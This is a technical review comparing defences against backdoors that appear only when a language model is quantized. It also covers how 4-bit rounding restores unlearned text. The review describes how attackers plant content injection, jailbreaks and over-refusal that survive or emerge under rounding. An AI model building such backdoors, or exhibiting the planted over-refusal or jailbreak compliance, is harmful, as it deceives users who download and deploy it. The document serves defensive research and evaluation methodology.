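A simpler explanation is that the real and shuffled versions of $\delta$ may both work best when they change about the same number of rounded values. The real $\delta$ always pushes a weight towards its nearest midpoint, while a shuffled one does so only half the time. For evenly spread weights, a shuffled shift changes about 20% of the rounded values when $\alpha$ is 0.8, and the real shift reaches 20% at 0.25. If so, the experiment shows that QVec is an efficient way to change rounding decisions, but not that it singles out the harmful ones.

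### Choosing alpha under a limit on lost accuracy

The software tries a list of values for $\alpha$ and measures accuracy on a validation set, which for language models is MMLU. It keeps a value only if the corrected model passes two tests, one before quantization and one after:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(W') \ge \tau\,\mathrm{Acc}(W), \qquad \mathrm{Acc}(Q(W')) \ge \tau\,\mathrm{Acc}(Q(W))$$

The tolerance $\tau$ is the share of the score that the model must keep. At 0.95, a quantized model that scores 40 can fall to 38 and still pass. The software picks the value of $\alpha$ with the lowest attack success rate among those that pass. If none passes, it sets $\alpha$ to zero, which leaves the model undefended.

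A stricter limit on lost accuracy can therefore mean less protection. On MobileNetV2, another image classifier, raising $\tau$ from 0.95 to 0.98 at 4 bits increased accuracy from 87.5% to 90.9% but also increased the attack success rate from 9% to 18%. On a harder image set, no $\alpha$ met the 0.98 limit for a 4-bit ResNet-18, and the attack success rate stayed at 97%. With the limit at 0.95, QVec cut the rate to 10%.

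The last step of the selection is hard to carry out because measuring attack success requires examples of the attack, and Yang and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's aim. The defender can't choose $\alpha$ by accuracy alone, because an $\alpha$ of zero always passes both tests. A defender without attack examples could take the largest $\alpha$ that passes, but would not know whether it was large enough.

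### Results on Gemma-2B

Yang and colleagues tested QVec on Gemma-2B against content injection and over-refusal, and compared it with noise at a scale of 0.001. The "behaviour" columns give the percentage of answers that contain the attacker's keyword or an unwarranted refusal. The last column gives chance-corrected retention on MMLU, the share of the undefended quantized model's above-chance accuracy that remains with QVec.

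| Attack | Format | Behaviour, no defence | Noise | QVec | MMLU, no defence | Noise | QVec | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | INT8 | 92.9 | 2.7 | 0.07 | 39.3 | 37.9 | 38.2 | 92% |
| Injection | FP4 | 80.4 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 90% |
| Injection | NF4 | 89.3 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 38.9 | 30.7 | 31.9 | 50% |
| Over-refusal | INT8 | 25.9 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 39.1 | 38.7 | 36.1 | 79% |
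| Over-refusal | FP4 | 60.7 | 3.7 | 10.3 | 33.3 | 32.8 | 30.1 | 61% |
| Over-refusal | NF4 | 39.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 38.8 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 106% |

QVec protects very well against content injection. The keyword appears in 0.07% of answers in every format, the same rate as at full precision. QVec protects less completely against over-refusal, especially at FP4, where 10.3% of answers are still unwarranted refusals, compared with 2.4% at full precision.

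The paper says that QVec stops content injection "while preserving MMLU and TruthfulQA scores". This is fair for INT8 and FP4, where the defence lowers MMLU by about one point, but wrong for NF4, where it lowers MMLU by 7.0 points. That drop is about twelve standard errors of the difference between two independent scores. Gemma-2B started less than 14 points above guessing, so the defence removed about half of that margin.

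For over-refusal, the paper reports success "without degrading task utility", but MMLU fell by 3.0 points at INT8 and 3.2 at FP4. Only the NF4 model kept its score. It scored higher than the full-precision version's 36.4, but so did the undefended NF4 model, so most of that gain came before the defence.

Three of the six models lost more than 5% of their MMLU score, so they would have failed the test for $\alpha$ with $\tau$ at 0.95. The paper gives limits of 0.95 and 0.98 for its image classifiers but none for Gemma-2B. The TruthfulQA scores don't support the claim much either. With QVec they are all between 20 and 21, which is close to the score expected from random guessing if they are MC1 scores.

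The accuracy loss from QVec doesn't follow bit-width in any simple way. FP4 and NF4 both use 4 bits, but their losses differ by 6 points for content injection, and the order reverses for over-refusal. Each row is a separately attacked model with one setting of $\alpha$, so the differences may come from the attack or the choice of $\alpha$ as much as from the number format.

On Gemma-2B, QVec isn't consistently better than noise. QVec did better against content injection at INT8, with fewer keywords and a similar MMLU score. Against over-refusal at FP4, noise left fewer refusals and reduced accuracy less. Both defences lost 7 to 8 points against content injection at NF4, which suggests that this loss isn't specific to QVec.

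### Why one setting controls both protection and damage

Both defences change weights regardless of what they do. The noise is random, and QVec's shift depends only on the distance between a weight and its rounded value. Both therefore treat a weight that supports the planted behaviour the same way as one that helps the model recall a fact, if the two are equally far from their rounded values. Many weights probably contribute to both the planted behaviour and factual recall.

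Changing fewer layers may not avoid the accuracy cost. Yang and colleagues applied QVec separately to the first, middle and last six of Gemma-2B's 18 layers. Attack success fell in all three cases, sharply at an $\alpha$ of about 0.4 for the early and middle layers and more gradually for the late ones. The planted behaviour therefore depends on weights throughout the model, as ordinary abilities do.

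Raising $\alpha$ or $\sigma$ changes more rounding decisions of both kinds. The defences can still work because the planted behaviour sometimes breaks before general ability does. In the Llama example, noise of 0.001 stopped all three behaviours and preserved most of the MMLU score. The range of settings that stop the attack without doing too much damage depends on the model, attack and format, and the accuracy limit can't widen that range. The limit can rule out an $\alpha$ that does too much damage, but it can't repair the useful weights or confine the rounding changes to the harmful ones.

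Rounding a weight to its second-nearest value is not necessarily harmful, since GPTQ often does this to offset other rounding errors. QVec, however, changes weights without checking the effect on each layer's output, and measures only the total damage afterwards. Seo and colleagues make a related criticism, that earlier defences concentrate on how to change the weights without examining which effects of quantization need repair.

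### Paying in computation or memory instead

A defence can avoid much of this accuracy loss by leaving the function the model computes unchanged and adding computation each time the model runs. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) applies this approach to a different threat, the corruption of weights in memory. Hardware faults can flip single bits of a stored weight, and attackers can sometimes cause such flips deliberately. In one of the paper's tests, a single flipped bit in an INT8 version of Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 5.18 to about 21,800.

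That bit did so much damage because the corrupted weight multiplied an outlier activation, which magnified the error. The defence spreads each outlier over many channels by rotating the activations, and applies the matching rotation to the weights. If $X$ holds the activations, $W$ the weights and $R$ the rotation, then

$$XW = (XR)(R^{\top}W),$$

because $RR^{\top}$ is the identity matrix.

With two channels, the rotation turns activations $(a, b)$ into $\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\right)$. Activations of 6 and 0.2 become about 4.38 and 4.10, and weights of 0.1 and 0.3 become about 0.28 and −0.14. The output stays 0.66, but an error of 1 in the first stored weight now changes it by 4.4 instead of 6. Spread evenly over 4,096 channels, an activation of 6 would contribute only about 0.09 to each.

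The two sides are exactly equal only before rounding. The software rotates the weights before quantizing them, so the rounding errors differ from those of the ordinary INT8 model. The effect on accuracy seems to be small. After an attacker had flipped 30 carefully chosen bits, the protected Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.20, compared with 5.18 for the undamaged, unprotected model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 6.25 and 6.13.

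The main cost is time. The weights need rotating only once, but the software must rotate the activations whenever the model runs. Liu and Chen measured the overhead on an NVIDIA H200 graphics processor with eight inputs at a time:

| Model | Extra storage | Extra time to read the prompt | Extra time per written token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.58% | 14.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.20% | 9.4% | 0.5% |
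| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.10% | 5.2% | 4.1% |

The extra storage is negligible, about 10 MB for Mistral-Nemo, the largest of the four models, but every request takes longer. Noise and QVec don't add this delay, because the defended model has the same size and format as an ordinary quantized one.

The rotation isn't a substitute for QVec, because it aims to preserve the model's behaviour while making it less sensitive to later damage, whereas a defence against a backdoor has to change what the quantized model does. Rotated weights round differently, which might also disrupt a backdoor, but Liu and Chen did not test this. Backdoor defences can also require extra memory. ReQOR, for example, stores a small high-precision correction alongside the quantized weights.

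## Separating quantization loss from defence cost: tests on clean and attacked models

How much a defence lowers accuracy depends on whether the model has already been attacked. QVec, which shifts weights away from their rounded values before quantization, lowers the MMLU score of a clean Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 0.4 points and that of versions with a backdoor by an average of 4.9. Both figures matter because someone who quantizes a downloaded model usually doesn't know whether it has a backdoor.

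### Six scores for one defence

A test can use a clean or an attacked model, at full precision or quantized, with or without the defence. Six of these eight combinations are enough to separate the main effects. Let $F$ be the score at full precision, $Q$ the score after quantization, and $D$ the score after defence and quantization. The subscripts $c$ and $a$ mark clean and attacked models.

$$\text{quantization loss} = F_c - Q_c$$

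$$\text{defence cost, clean} = Q_c - D_c \qquad\qquad \text{defence cost, attacked} = Q_a - D_a$$

$$\text{interaction} = (Q_a - D_a) - (Q_c - D_c)$$

A positive interaction means that the defence costs more accuracy on attacked models than on clean ones. Seo and colleagues report all six scores for several defences. These are the MMLU scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with QVec:

| Model | Full precision | Quantized | Quantized with QVec |
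|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.30 | 60.60 | 60.17 |
| Attacked | 58.41 | 54.78 | 49.92 |

The clean quantized scores are averages over INT8, NF4 and FP4. The attacked scores are averages over 27 combinations of attack, planted behaviour and format. The quantization loss is 1.70 points. QVec lowers the score by 0.43 points on the clean model and by 4.87 on the attacked models (the paper's figure, from unrounded scores). The interaction is the difference between these two drops, 4.44 points.

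The defended quantized model scores 49.92, which is 12.4 points below the clean full-precision model's 62.30, but QVec accounts for only 4.9 of those points. The attacker's changes to the full-precision model account for 3.9, and quantizing the attacked model accounts for another 3.6.

### Why the attacked model is a poor baseline

The 3.6-point gap between the attacked model and its quantized version comes from the way attackers build these models, although it looks like a quantization loss. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack for language models. The attacker first fine-tunes a model to misbehave and quantizes it. Each full-precision weight can move within a small range and still round to the same quantized value. The attacker then trains the bad behaviour out of the full-precision model, moving any weight that leaves its range back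 to the edge so that the model still rounds to the harmful version.

The full-precision and quantized versions of an attacked model have therefore had different training. The gap between their scores combines the effect of rounding with the effect of the attacker's repair work, so only the clean model gives a reliable measure of quantization loss. An attacked model can even score higher after quantization. In one configuration that Seo and colleagues tested, the attacked Llama model scored 60.2 on MMLU at full precision and 62.1 at INT8.

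The choice of baseline can also change the verdict on a defence. Yang and colleagues tested QVec on StarCoder-1B, a small code model with a backdoor that makes it write insecure programs after quantization:

| Version of StarCoder-1B | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked, full precision | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| Attacked, INT8 | 13.7 | 25.2 |
| Attacked, INT8 with QVec | 11.3 | 20.2 |

With QVec, the model scores 2.4 points lower on HumanEval than the attacked INT8 model, but no lower than the full-precision model. The 2.4-point drop is the defence cost as defined above, because only the defence differs in that comparison. But the drop doesn't show that QVec damaged the model's original programming ability. The attacker's fine-tuning may have raised the INT8 score, and QVec may have undone some of that fine-tuning.

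The difference could also be chance. One HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points, so 2.4 points is about four problems, and the standard error of a score this low is about 2.5 points. The choice of baseline matters more on MBPP. The NF4 model scored 27.4 without QVec and 19.8 with it, a drop of 7.6 points, but its full-precision version scored 20.3, and the drop from that baseline is only 0.5 points.

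Neither comparison includes a clean model, because the full-precision models in this test had already been attacked. Egashira and colleagues report a HumanEval score of 14.9 for the original StarCoder-1B, which would put the defended model 3.6 points behind. However, their attacked versions scored 18.0 at full precision and 16.1 at INT8, well above the 11.1 and 13.7 that Yang and colleagues measured. The two studies differ by more than the effect in question, so a baseline from one can't reliably establish the defence's cost in the other.

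Egashira and colleagues report a fuller set of HumanEval scores for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The original model scored 51.3. The attacked model scored 48.7 at full precision and 43.6 at INT8. Adding random noise as a defence raised the INT8 score by 4.2 points, to 47.8. That is still 0.9 points below the attacked model at full precision, which is the file a user would have downloaded, and 3.5 points below the original.

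They also tested one of the two combinations missing from the six, noise without quantization. The score fell only from 48.7 to 48.0, so the noise alone did little damage to coding. They did not add noise to the original Phi-2, so the effect of noise on a clean model is unknown.

### Costs on clean and attacked models

Seo and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. They compared their own method, ReQOR, with five earlier ones: random noise, QVec, FlipGuard, QuantGuard and L²QER, a method for correcting rounding errors.

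FlipGuard modifies the weights that have large rounding errors. Its developers use attack success rates to choose its settings, but Seo and colleagues fixed its main setting at 15%. QuantGuard learns whether to round weights up or down, using 1,000 harmless prompts and no examples of the attack. Li, Cai and colleagues had earlier defended image classifiers by learning when not to round to the nearest value (*Nearest is Not Dearest*, 2024).

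The table gives MMLU costs in points, first on the clean model and then on the attacked ones. A negative cost is a gain. The noise scale is 0.001 for the attacked models, but the paper doesn't state it for the clean ones.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization loss (clean) | 1.70 | 0.62 | 2.83 | 2.35 |
| Noise | 1.09 / −0.72 | 2.36 / 2.68 | −0.16 / 0.51 | −0.03 / 0.38 |
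| QVec | 0.43 / 4.87 | 0.40 / 11.44 | 0.91 / 5.55 | 0.15 / 5.92 |
| FlipGuard | 1.71 / 0.38 | 0.88 / 2.70 | 3.01 / 2.86 | 0.84 / 1.67 |
| QuantGuard | 0.07 / −1.41 | 0.30 / 0.30 | −0.10 / −0.44 | −0.04 / 0.28 |
| ReQOR (full) | −0.93 / −3.20 | −0.76 / −0.89 | −2.22 / −2.97 | −1.90 / −1.63 |

On attacked models, QVec appears to lower accuracy far more than the other defences, but on clean models it lowers accuracy less than FlipGuard in all four cases. Someone who applies a defence to every model they download, and whose downloads are mostly clean, would therefore lose less accuracy with QVec than with FlipGuard. QuantGuard does better still, with almost no loss of accuracy on any clean model.

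On Gemma-2-2B, QVec lowers the score by 0.40 points for the clean model and 11.44 points for the attacked ones. After correction for guessing, it preserves 99% of the clean quantized model's score but only 51% of the attacked models' score.

The way attackers repair the full-precision model may explain why QVec reduces accuracy so much more after an attack. The repair probably leaves many weights halfway between two permitted values. QVec pushes those weights past the midpoint, so they round in the opposite direction. In an attacked model, these changes would follow a pattern set by the attacker's training and could add up to a large change in behaviour, whereas in a clean model they would be fairly random and partly cancel out. Neither paper tests this explanation.

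Seo and colleagues set QVec's $\alpha$ to 0.3 throughout, without the search and accuracy limit that Yang and colleagues proposed. In one Gemma configuration, this fixed setting reduced MMLU from 56.5 to 28.4. An accuracy check would have detected this drop without any knowledge of the attack, so the 11.44-point loss reflects one fixed setting and probably overstates the loss from a tuned QVec.

### What the averages hide

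The clean models' scores in each format show how much the average quantization loss conceals:

| Clean model | INT8 loss | NF4 loss | FP4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 | 2.48 | 2.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.05 | 0.58 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.83 | 1.16 | 6.49 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.31 | 1.98 | 4.72 |

Qwen2.5-3B's average loss of 2.83 points is a poor estimate of the loss in any of its three formats. The study reports defended scores for clean models only as averages, so a defence that barely lowers accuracy on average could still lower it substantially at FP4. Very small differences are also unreliable. The clean Llama scores in the three formats average 60.47, but the comparison of defences lists 60.60 for that average.

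Full results are available for attacked models. On Llama, QVec lowered MMLU by an average of 8.2 points at NF4 and 7.6 at FP4, and the overall average implies a gain of about 1.3 points at INT8. The effect varied even more with the planted behaviour. Under an attack called ACL, QVec raised the NF4 model's score by 15.3 points when the planted behaviour was over-refusal, but lowered it by 31.4 points, to the level of guessing, when the behaviour was a jailbreak.

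Results like the over-refusal one also explain FlipGuard's low average cost on attacked Llama models. The planted refusals seem to have spread to the test questions, since the undefended ACL model scored only 35.7 at NF4 and 30.8 at FP4. FlipGuard raised both scores to about 52. Without these two configurations, its average cost would be about 1.9 points instead of 0.38, close to its cost of 1.71 on the clean model. The defence cost measured on an attacked model is therefore the damage the defence causes minus the attack damage it repairs.

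Some attacked models are too badly damaged for any cost to be measured. Seo and colleagues excluded the INT8 version of Gemma with the ACL jailbreak because its full-precision model already complied with 67% of harmful requests. They kept the NF4 and FP4 versions, although their full-precision models scored 25.1 and 25.3 on MMLU, no better than guessing, compared with 56.6 for the clean Gemma model.

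### TruthfulQA costs

The same calculation gives these costs on TruthfulQA:

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization loss (clean) | 0.67 | −0.05 | 2.30 | 1.28 |
| Noise | −0.22 / −0.40 | 2.41 / 2.41 | −0.56 / −2.01 | −1.50 / −0.83 |
| QVec | 0.39 / 0.06 | 1.33 / 4.14 | 1.09 / 0.23 | 0.15 / −0.53 |
| FlipGuard | 0.18 / −0.41 | 0.85 / 0.69 | 3.51 / −0.22 | −0.84 / −0.96 |
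| QuantGuard | −0.27 / −0.10 | 0.20 / 1.68 | −0.36 / −1.75 | −0.27 / −0.47 |
| ReQOR (full) | −0.92 / −0.29 | 0.04 / 1.26 | −1.31 / −2.03 | −1.20 / −1.41 |

Most of these costs are smaller than 1.7 points, the standard error of one TruthfulQA score. For Llama, QVec's interaction is −0.33 on TruthfulQA and 4.44 on MMLU. Judging by TruthfulQA alone, the attack would seem to make no difference to the cost.

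The individual results are far less reassuring than the average. In the ACL attack at NF4, the Llama model with planted over-refusal scored 64.8 on TruthfulQA and the one with the planted jailbreak scored 28.5, while the clean NF4 model scored 50.4. QVec moved the two attacked models to 48.7 and 49.7. This counts as a loss of 16 points for the first and a gain of 21 for the second, and the two changes largely cancel when averaged.

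The second model's apparent return to normal is also misleading, because QVec reduced that model to guessing on MMLU. As with the models ruined by heavy noise, a TruthfulQA score near 50 doesn't show that the model still works, so the score needs checking against another benchmark.

### How ReQOR restores full-precision computation

ReQOR is the only defence in the comparison that raised MMLU on every clean and attacked model. It leaves the quantized weights alone and adds a correction to each layer's output:

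1. The software runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts and records the inputs that reach each layer.
2. It feeds the same inputs to the full-precision version of that layer and records the difference between the two outputs. Using identical inputs excludes errors inherited from earlier layers.
3. It finds the directions in which these differences are largest, using singular value decomposition.
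4. It adds the full-precision layer's output back along those directions.

If $f_F$ and $f_Q$ are the full-precision and quantized layers and the columns of $B$ are the chosen directions, the corrected layer computes

$$f^{*}(x) = f_Q(x) + \bigl(f_F(x) - f_Q(x)\bigr)BB^{\top}.$$

Suppose for some input the quantized layer gives (2.0, 1.0) and the full-precision layer gives (2.3, 1.1). If $B$ contains only the first direction, the corrected output is (2.3, 1.0). The first number now matches the full-precision model, and the second still has its rounding error.

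The model can run without the full-precision weights. For a layer without a bias term, the software computes $K = (W_F - W_Q)^{\top}B$ once, where $W_F$ and $W_Q$ are the layer's full-precision and quantized weights. It then stores $K$ and $B$ and adds $xKB^{\top}$ to the quantized output. The number of directions, called the rank, sets the size of these two matrices.

Clean Qwen2.5-3B loses 2.83 points on MMLU when quantized, and full ReQOR, which restores every direction it observes, recovers 2.22 of them. The clean model has no backdoor, so removing one cannot explain this gain. On attacked models, ReQOR can also recover abilities that the attacker's repair training added to the full-precision version.

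The attacked model's full-precision version also limits what ReQOR can achieve. The attacked Llama models average 57.98 with full ReQOR, close to their full-precision average of 58.41 but well below the clean model's 62.30. Some Gemma models had already fallen to guessing-level accuracy at full precision, and ReQOR returned them to that level. One rose to 32.9 on MMLU when quantized and fell back to 24.5 with ReQOR.

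### ReQOR's memory cost

ReQOR adds memory, which offsets part of the saving from quantization. Averaged over four models and three formats, the quantized models take 2.81 GiB alone, 4.90 GiB with full ReQOR, and 2.90 GiB with ReQOR limited to 32 directions per layer.

Seo and colleagues report an average model size of 9.74 GiB at 32 bits, so the same models would take about 4.87 GiB at 16 bits. Full ReQOR therefore saves no memory compared with 16-bit weights. Since these attacks target only the 8-bit and 4-bit formats, anyone with room for full ReQOR could run the model at 16 bits instead.

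The correction's size depends largely on how much text the software uses to find the directions. On Qwen2.5-3B, it takes 570 MiB with 10 prompts, 2,653 MiB with 50 and 4,950 MiB with 100. Average attack success stayed below 1% in all three cases.

The 32-direction version is more practical. In a test on Qwen2.5-3B with planted content injection, it raised MMLU from 61.3 to 63.5 and lowered attack success from 22% to 0.4%. Full ReQOR scored only slightly higher on MMLU, at 63.9, but took 5.48 GiB instead of 2.99 GiB. Across all the main attacks, the 32-direction version raised each model's average MMLU score by 0.5 to 2.3 points.

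L²QER is a useful comparison because its correction is the same size as ReQOR's but is intended only to reduce quantization error. It raised MMLU more than 32-direction ReQOR on all four models, but left attack success as high as 61% in some settings, so recovering accuracy is not enough to stop these attacks. In three test cases, restoring the 32 largest directions eliminated the planted behaviour, while restoring 32 random directions from the same set left most of it in place.

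Against ACL over-refusal on Qwen2.5-1.5B, full ReQOR left an average attack success rate of 11%, mostly because the INT8 model still refused 31% of harmless requests. Seo and colleagues did not test ReQOR against attackers who know about it and try to keep the harmful differences small on ordinary prompts.

A small accuracy loss is of little value if the defence fails to stop the attack. Seo and colleagues also tested an attack that adds very large weights to a part of the model that suppresses the harmful behaviour. Quantization then rounds the neighbouring weights to zero, which disables that part. QVec lowered MMLU by only 1.15 points here but barely reduced attack success, from 68.2% to 65.6%. QuantGuard lowered MMLU by 0.1 points and left attack success at 69.4%. Full ReQOR cut attack success to 0.3% and raised MMLU by 0.55 points.

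Yang and colleagues had tested QVec on Gemma-2B against a different attack with very large weights. QVec reduced planted content injection from 89.7% to 0.3% and lowered the MMLU score by 0.6 points. It therefore worked against one attack of this kind but not the other.

### A measuring procedure

1. Start with the developer's original model and run the benchmarks at full precision and in the format planned for release. The difference is the quantization loss.
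2. Apply the defence to the original model, quantize it in the same format, and repeat the tests. This gives the defence cost on a clean model.
3. Repeat the full-precision, quantized and defended tests on attacked versions of the same model, with several planted behaviours. Record attack success alongside accuracy, and subtract the clean defence cost to get the interaction.
4. Choose the defence's settings without looking at attack success, as a real defender would have to. If the defence includes an accuracy check, apply it.
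5. Set aside attacked models that misbehave or score near guessing at full precision, and list them. Report each format and planted behaviour separately before averaging.
6. Compare the two versions' answers question by question and use a paired test, especially on HumanEval and TruthfulQA.
7. If the defence needs extra memory, compare it with an undefended model of the same total size.

Someone who has only a suspect download can still measure a defence's effect on it. But without the original model, they can't tell how much accuracy the attack had already removed or how much rounding alone would have removed.

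## Unlearning and refusal training in quantized models

Developers can also protect a model by training it further. Unlearning makes a trained model forget particular material, such as copyrighted books or personal data, without retraining it from scratch. Refusal training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Quantization can weaken both. After unlearning, quantization can also raise the model's scores on other tests, because it restores other knowledge that unlearning damaged as well as the forgotten text.

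### Forgotten text at 4 bits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. They started with models from the MUSE benchmark, which have about 7 billion weights and had been trained on both the material to forget and related material to keep. They applied six unlearning methods and quantized the resulting models with round-to-nearest.

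Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, moving the weights so that the loss on the unwanted text rises. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does much the same, but pushes less hard as the text becomes less likely. Either can wreck the rest of the model, so four of the six methods add a constraint and minimize

$$L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}} .$$

The second term either trains the model on the material to keep or penalizes KL divergence from the original model's predictions on that material, and $\alpha$ sets this term's weight.

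The table shows results for gradient ascent with the KL constraint. All scores measure word overlap, from 0 to 100. "Verbatim" measures how closely the model's continuations match passages it should have forgotten. "Forgotten" measures its answers to questions about those passages, and "kept" measures its answers to questions about the other material. The retrained model's training data excluded the passages to be forgotten.

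| Model | Bits | News: verbatim | Forgotten | Kept | Novels: verbatim | Forgotten | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | full | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Original | 4 | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| Retrained | full | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Retrained | 4 | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 | 13.6 | 24.1 | 62.0 |
| Unlearned | full | 14.1 | 27.1 | 23.1 | 13.0 | 15.1 | 33.7 |
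| Unlearned | 8 | 15.3 | 29.0 | 24.5 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 35.1 |
| Unlearned | 4 | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 | 75.6 | 34.6 | 51.3 |

Unlearning remains effective at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the unlearned model's memory scores are almost as high as the original model's at 4 bits. GPTQ and AWQ gave similar results on the news articles. The retrained model's memory scores barely change under quantization, so rounding doesn't create the memory, and the unlearned weights must still have contained it.

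Across the four constrained methods, Zhang and colleagues report that models retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The 83% seems to be measured against the quantized original model. In their example for the novels, retention rises from 13% to 89%, which matches 13.0/99.8 at full precision and 75.6/85.3 at 4 bits. Measured against the full-precision original's 99.8, the 89% would be 76%.

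The study measured kept knowledge in the original and unlearned models at both full precision and 4 bits, so the effect of quantization can be separated from that of the defence. On the news articles, quantization lowered the original's score by 7.0 points but raised the unlearned model's by 22.7. The unlearned model scored 32.1 points below the original at full precision but only 2.4 below at 4 bits, because rounding had undone most of the defence. For the novels, the gap at full precision is uncertain. It is either 33 or 15 points, because the paper gives the unlearned model's score as 33.7 in one table and 51.9 in another.

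### Why small weight changes disappear

Unlearning methods change the weights very little, to protect the model's other knowledge. The learning rate in these experiments was 0.00001, while Meta trained Llama-3-8B at up to 0.0003. The constraint to preserve other knowledge also keeps the weights near their original values.

Rounding erases a small change to a weight unless the change moves the weight across the midpoint between two permitted values. If those values are 0.08 and 0.18, a weight that unlearning moves from 0.11 to 0.11003 still rounds to 0.08, so its value in the quantized file does not change.

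In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured how much the weights of a Llama-2-7B model changed after constrained gradient ascent on the news articles. The average change was 0.00003, and 83% of the weights did not change. With one scale for the whole model, the 4-bit step was 0.268, about 9,000 times the average change. Even with a separate scale for each weight matrix, 99.94% of the weights rounded to the same value as in the original model.

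Practical 4-bit formats use small groups and have much finer steps. The share of weights that crosses a midpoint is roughly the average change divided by the step, as with random noise. For a step of 0.005, that share is only 0.6%.

Counting unchanged weights overstates the loss, however, because each weight that crosses a rounding boundary moves by a whole step. Suppose unlearning raises 10,000 weights by 0.00003 each, a total of 0.3. After rounding with a step of 0.005, about 60 of them move by 0.005 each, again totalling 0.3. Rounding preserves the update on average but makes it much noisier, because a few large jumps replace many small, coordinated changes. This may help explain why unlearning survives at 8 bits, even though Mishra and Mehreen found that 99% of the weights rounded to their old values there too.

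Dropping the constraint doesn't solve the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, after unconstrained gradient ascent, the 4-bit model had no memory of the unwanted text, but it also had none of the knowledge it was meant to keep. Unconstrained NPO also scored zero on both measures at full precision, but on the news articles, rounding to 4 bits brought verbatim memory back up to 16.2 and kept knowledge to 27.9.

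### Mixed results in later studies

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports a similar recovery with NPO on MUSE. The score for unwanted knowledge rose from 2.1 at full precision to 30.3 at 4 bits, while utility fell from 55.3 to 48.8. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reports that measures of recalled text fell in many of its 150 unlearned models after NF4 quantization.

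*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) repeats the MUSE experiments on Llama-2-7B and tests a remedy based on LoRA. The method freezes the original weights, trains two thin matrices for each weight matrix, and adds their product to that matrix before quantization. LoRA tolerates a higher learning rate, so the changes can be large enough to survive rounding. The table gives results for the novels, with the 16-bit score followed by the 4-bit score in each cell.

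| Method | Weights trained | Verbatim | Forgotten | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 99.7 / 94.8 | 47.1 / 36.4 | 69.6 / 51.1 |
| Gradient ascent, KL | all | 0.0 / 0.0 | 34.6 / 23.6 | 62.1 / 44.1 |
| Gradient ascent, KL | LoRA | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 62.2 / 50.3 |
| NPO, training on kept text | all | 54.6 / 41.2 | 33.4 / 25.6 | 60.1 / 50.2 |
| NPO, training on kept text | LoRA | 22.7 / 20.3 | 36.6 / 36.6 | 59.7 / 58.1 |
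| NPO, KL | all | 51.4 / 38.7 | 31.2 / 26.0 | 60.3 / 48.5 |
| NPO, KL | LoRA | 16.8 / 17.0 | 26.5 / 24.3 | 41.8 / 42.0 |

Abitante and colleagues propose LoRA as a way to stop quantization from restoring unlearned text, but in their tests the text mostly did not return even without LoRA. With ordinary gradient ascent and the KL constraint, verbatim memory stayed at zero at 4 bits, where Zhang and colleagues measured 75.6. The two teams tuned the methods separately, which may account for the difference. Quantizing to 4 bits can therefore restore unlearned text, but it does not always do so.

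This study also includes the original model at both precisions, so the cost of the defence is easy to calculate. At 4 bits, gradient ascent lowered the score by 7 points with ordinary training and by less than 1 with LoRA. For NPO with the KL constraint, the LoRA model forgot more, but its score fell by 9 points, compared with less than 3 for ordinary training. The NPO model trained with LoRA on the kept material scored 7 points above the quantized original. That gain isn't evidence of better general ability, because training on the material that the score tests could explain it.

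The LoRA model scored zero on forgotten knowledge, but Zhang and colleagues' retrained model, which had never seen the novels, scored 28.9, so the LoRA model may have stopped answering such questions altogether. On the news articles, the same method left a verbatim memory score of 41.7 at 4 bits, close to the original model's 46.4.

### The cost of making unlearning last

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, raises the learning rate tenfold. To limit the damage, it updates only the parts of the model where the forgetting loss has the largest gradients. The table gives 4-bit scores for the novels, first without SURE, then with it.

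| Method | Verbatim | Kept | MMLU | TruthfulQA (MC1) | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, training on kept text | 17.9 / 0.0 | 51.9 / 46.2 | 21.4 / 30.4 | 32.7 / 0.18 | 6.0 / 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, KL | 75.6 / 16.4 | 51.3 / 35.5 | 22.6 / 21.0 | 33.4 / 29.8 | 6.2 / 8.3 |
| NPO, training on kept text | 66.0 / 0.0 | 53.2 / 43.2 | 24.8 / 25.1 | 35.7 / 37.2 | 6.7 / 6.3 |
| NPO, KL | 70.9 / 16.1 | 50.4 / 34.9 | 27.0 / 23.4 | 34.3 / 31.1 | 6.5 / 8.0 |

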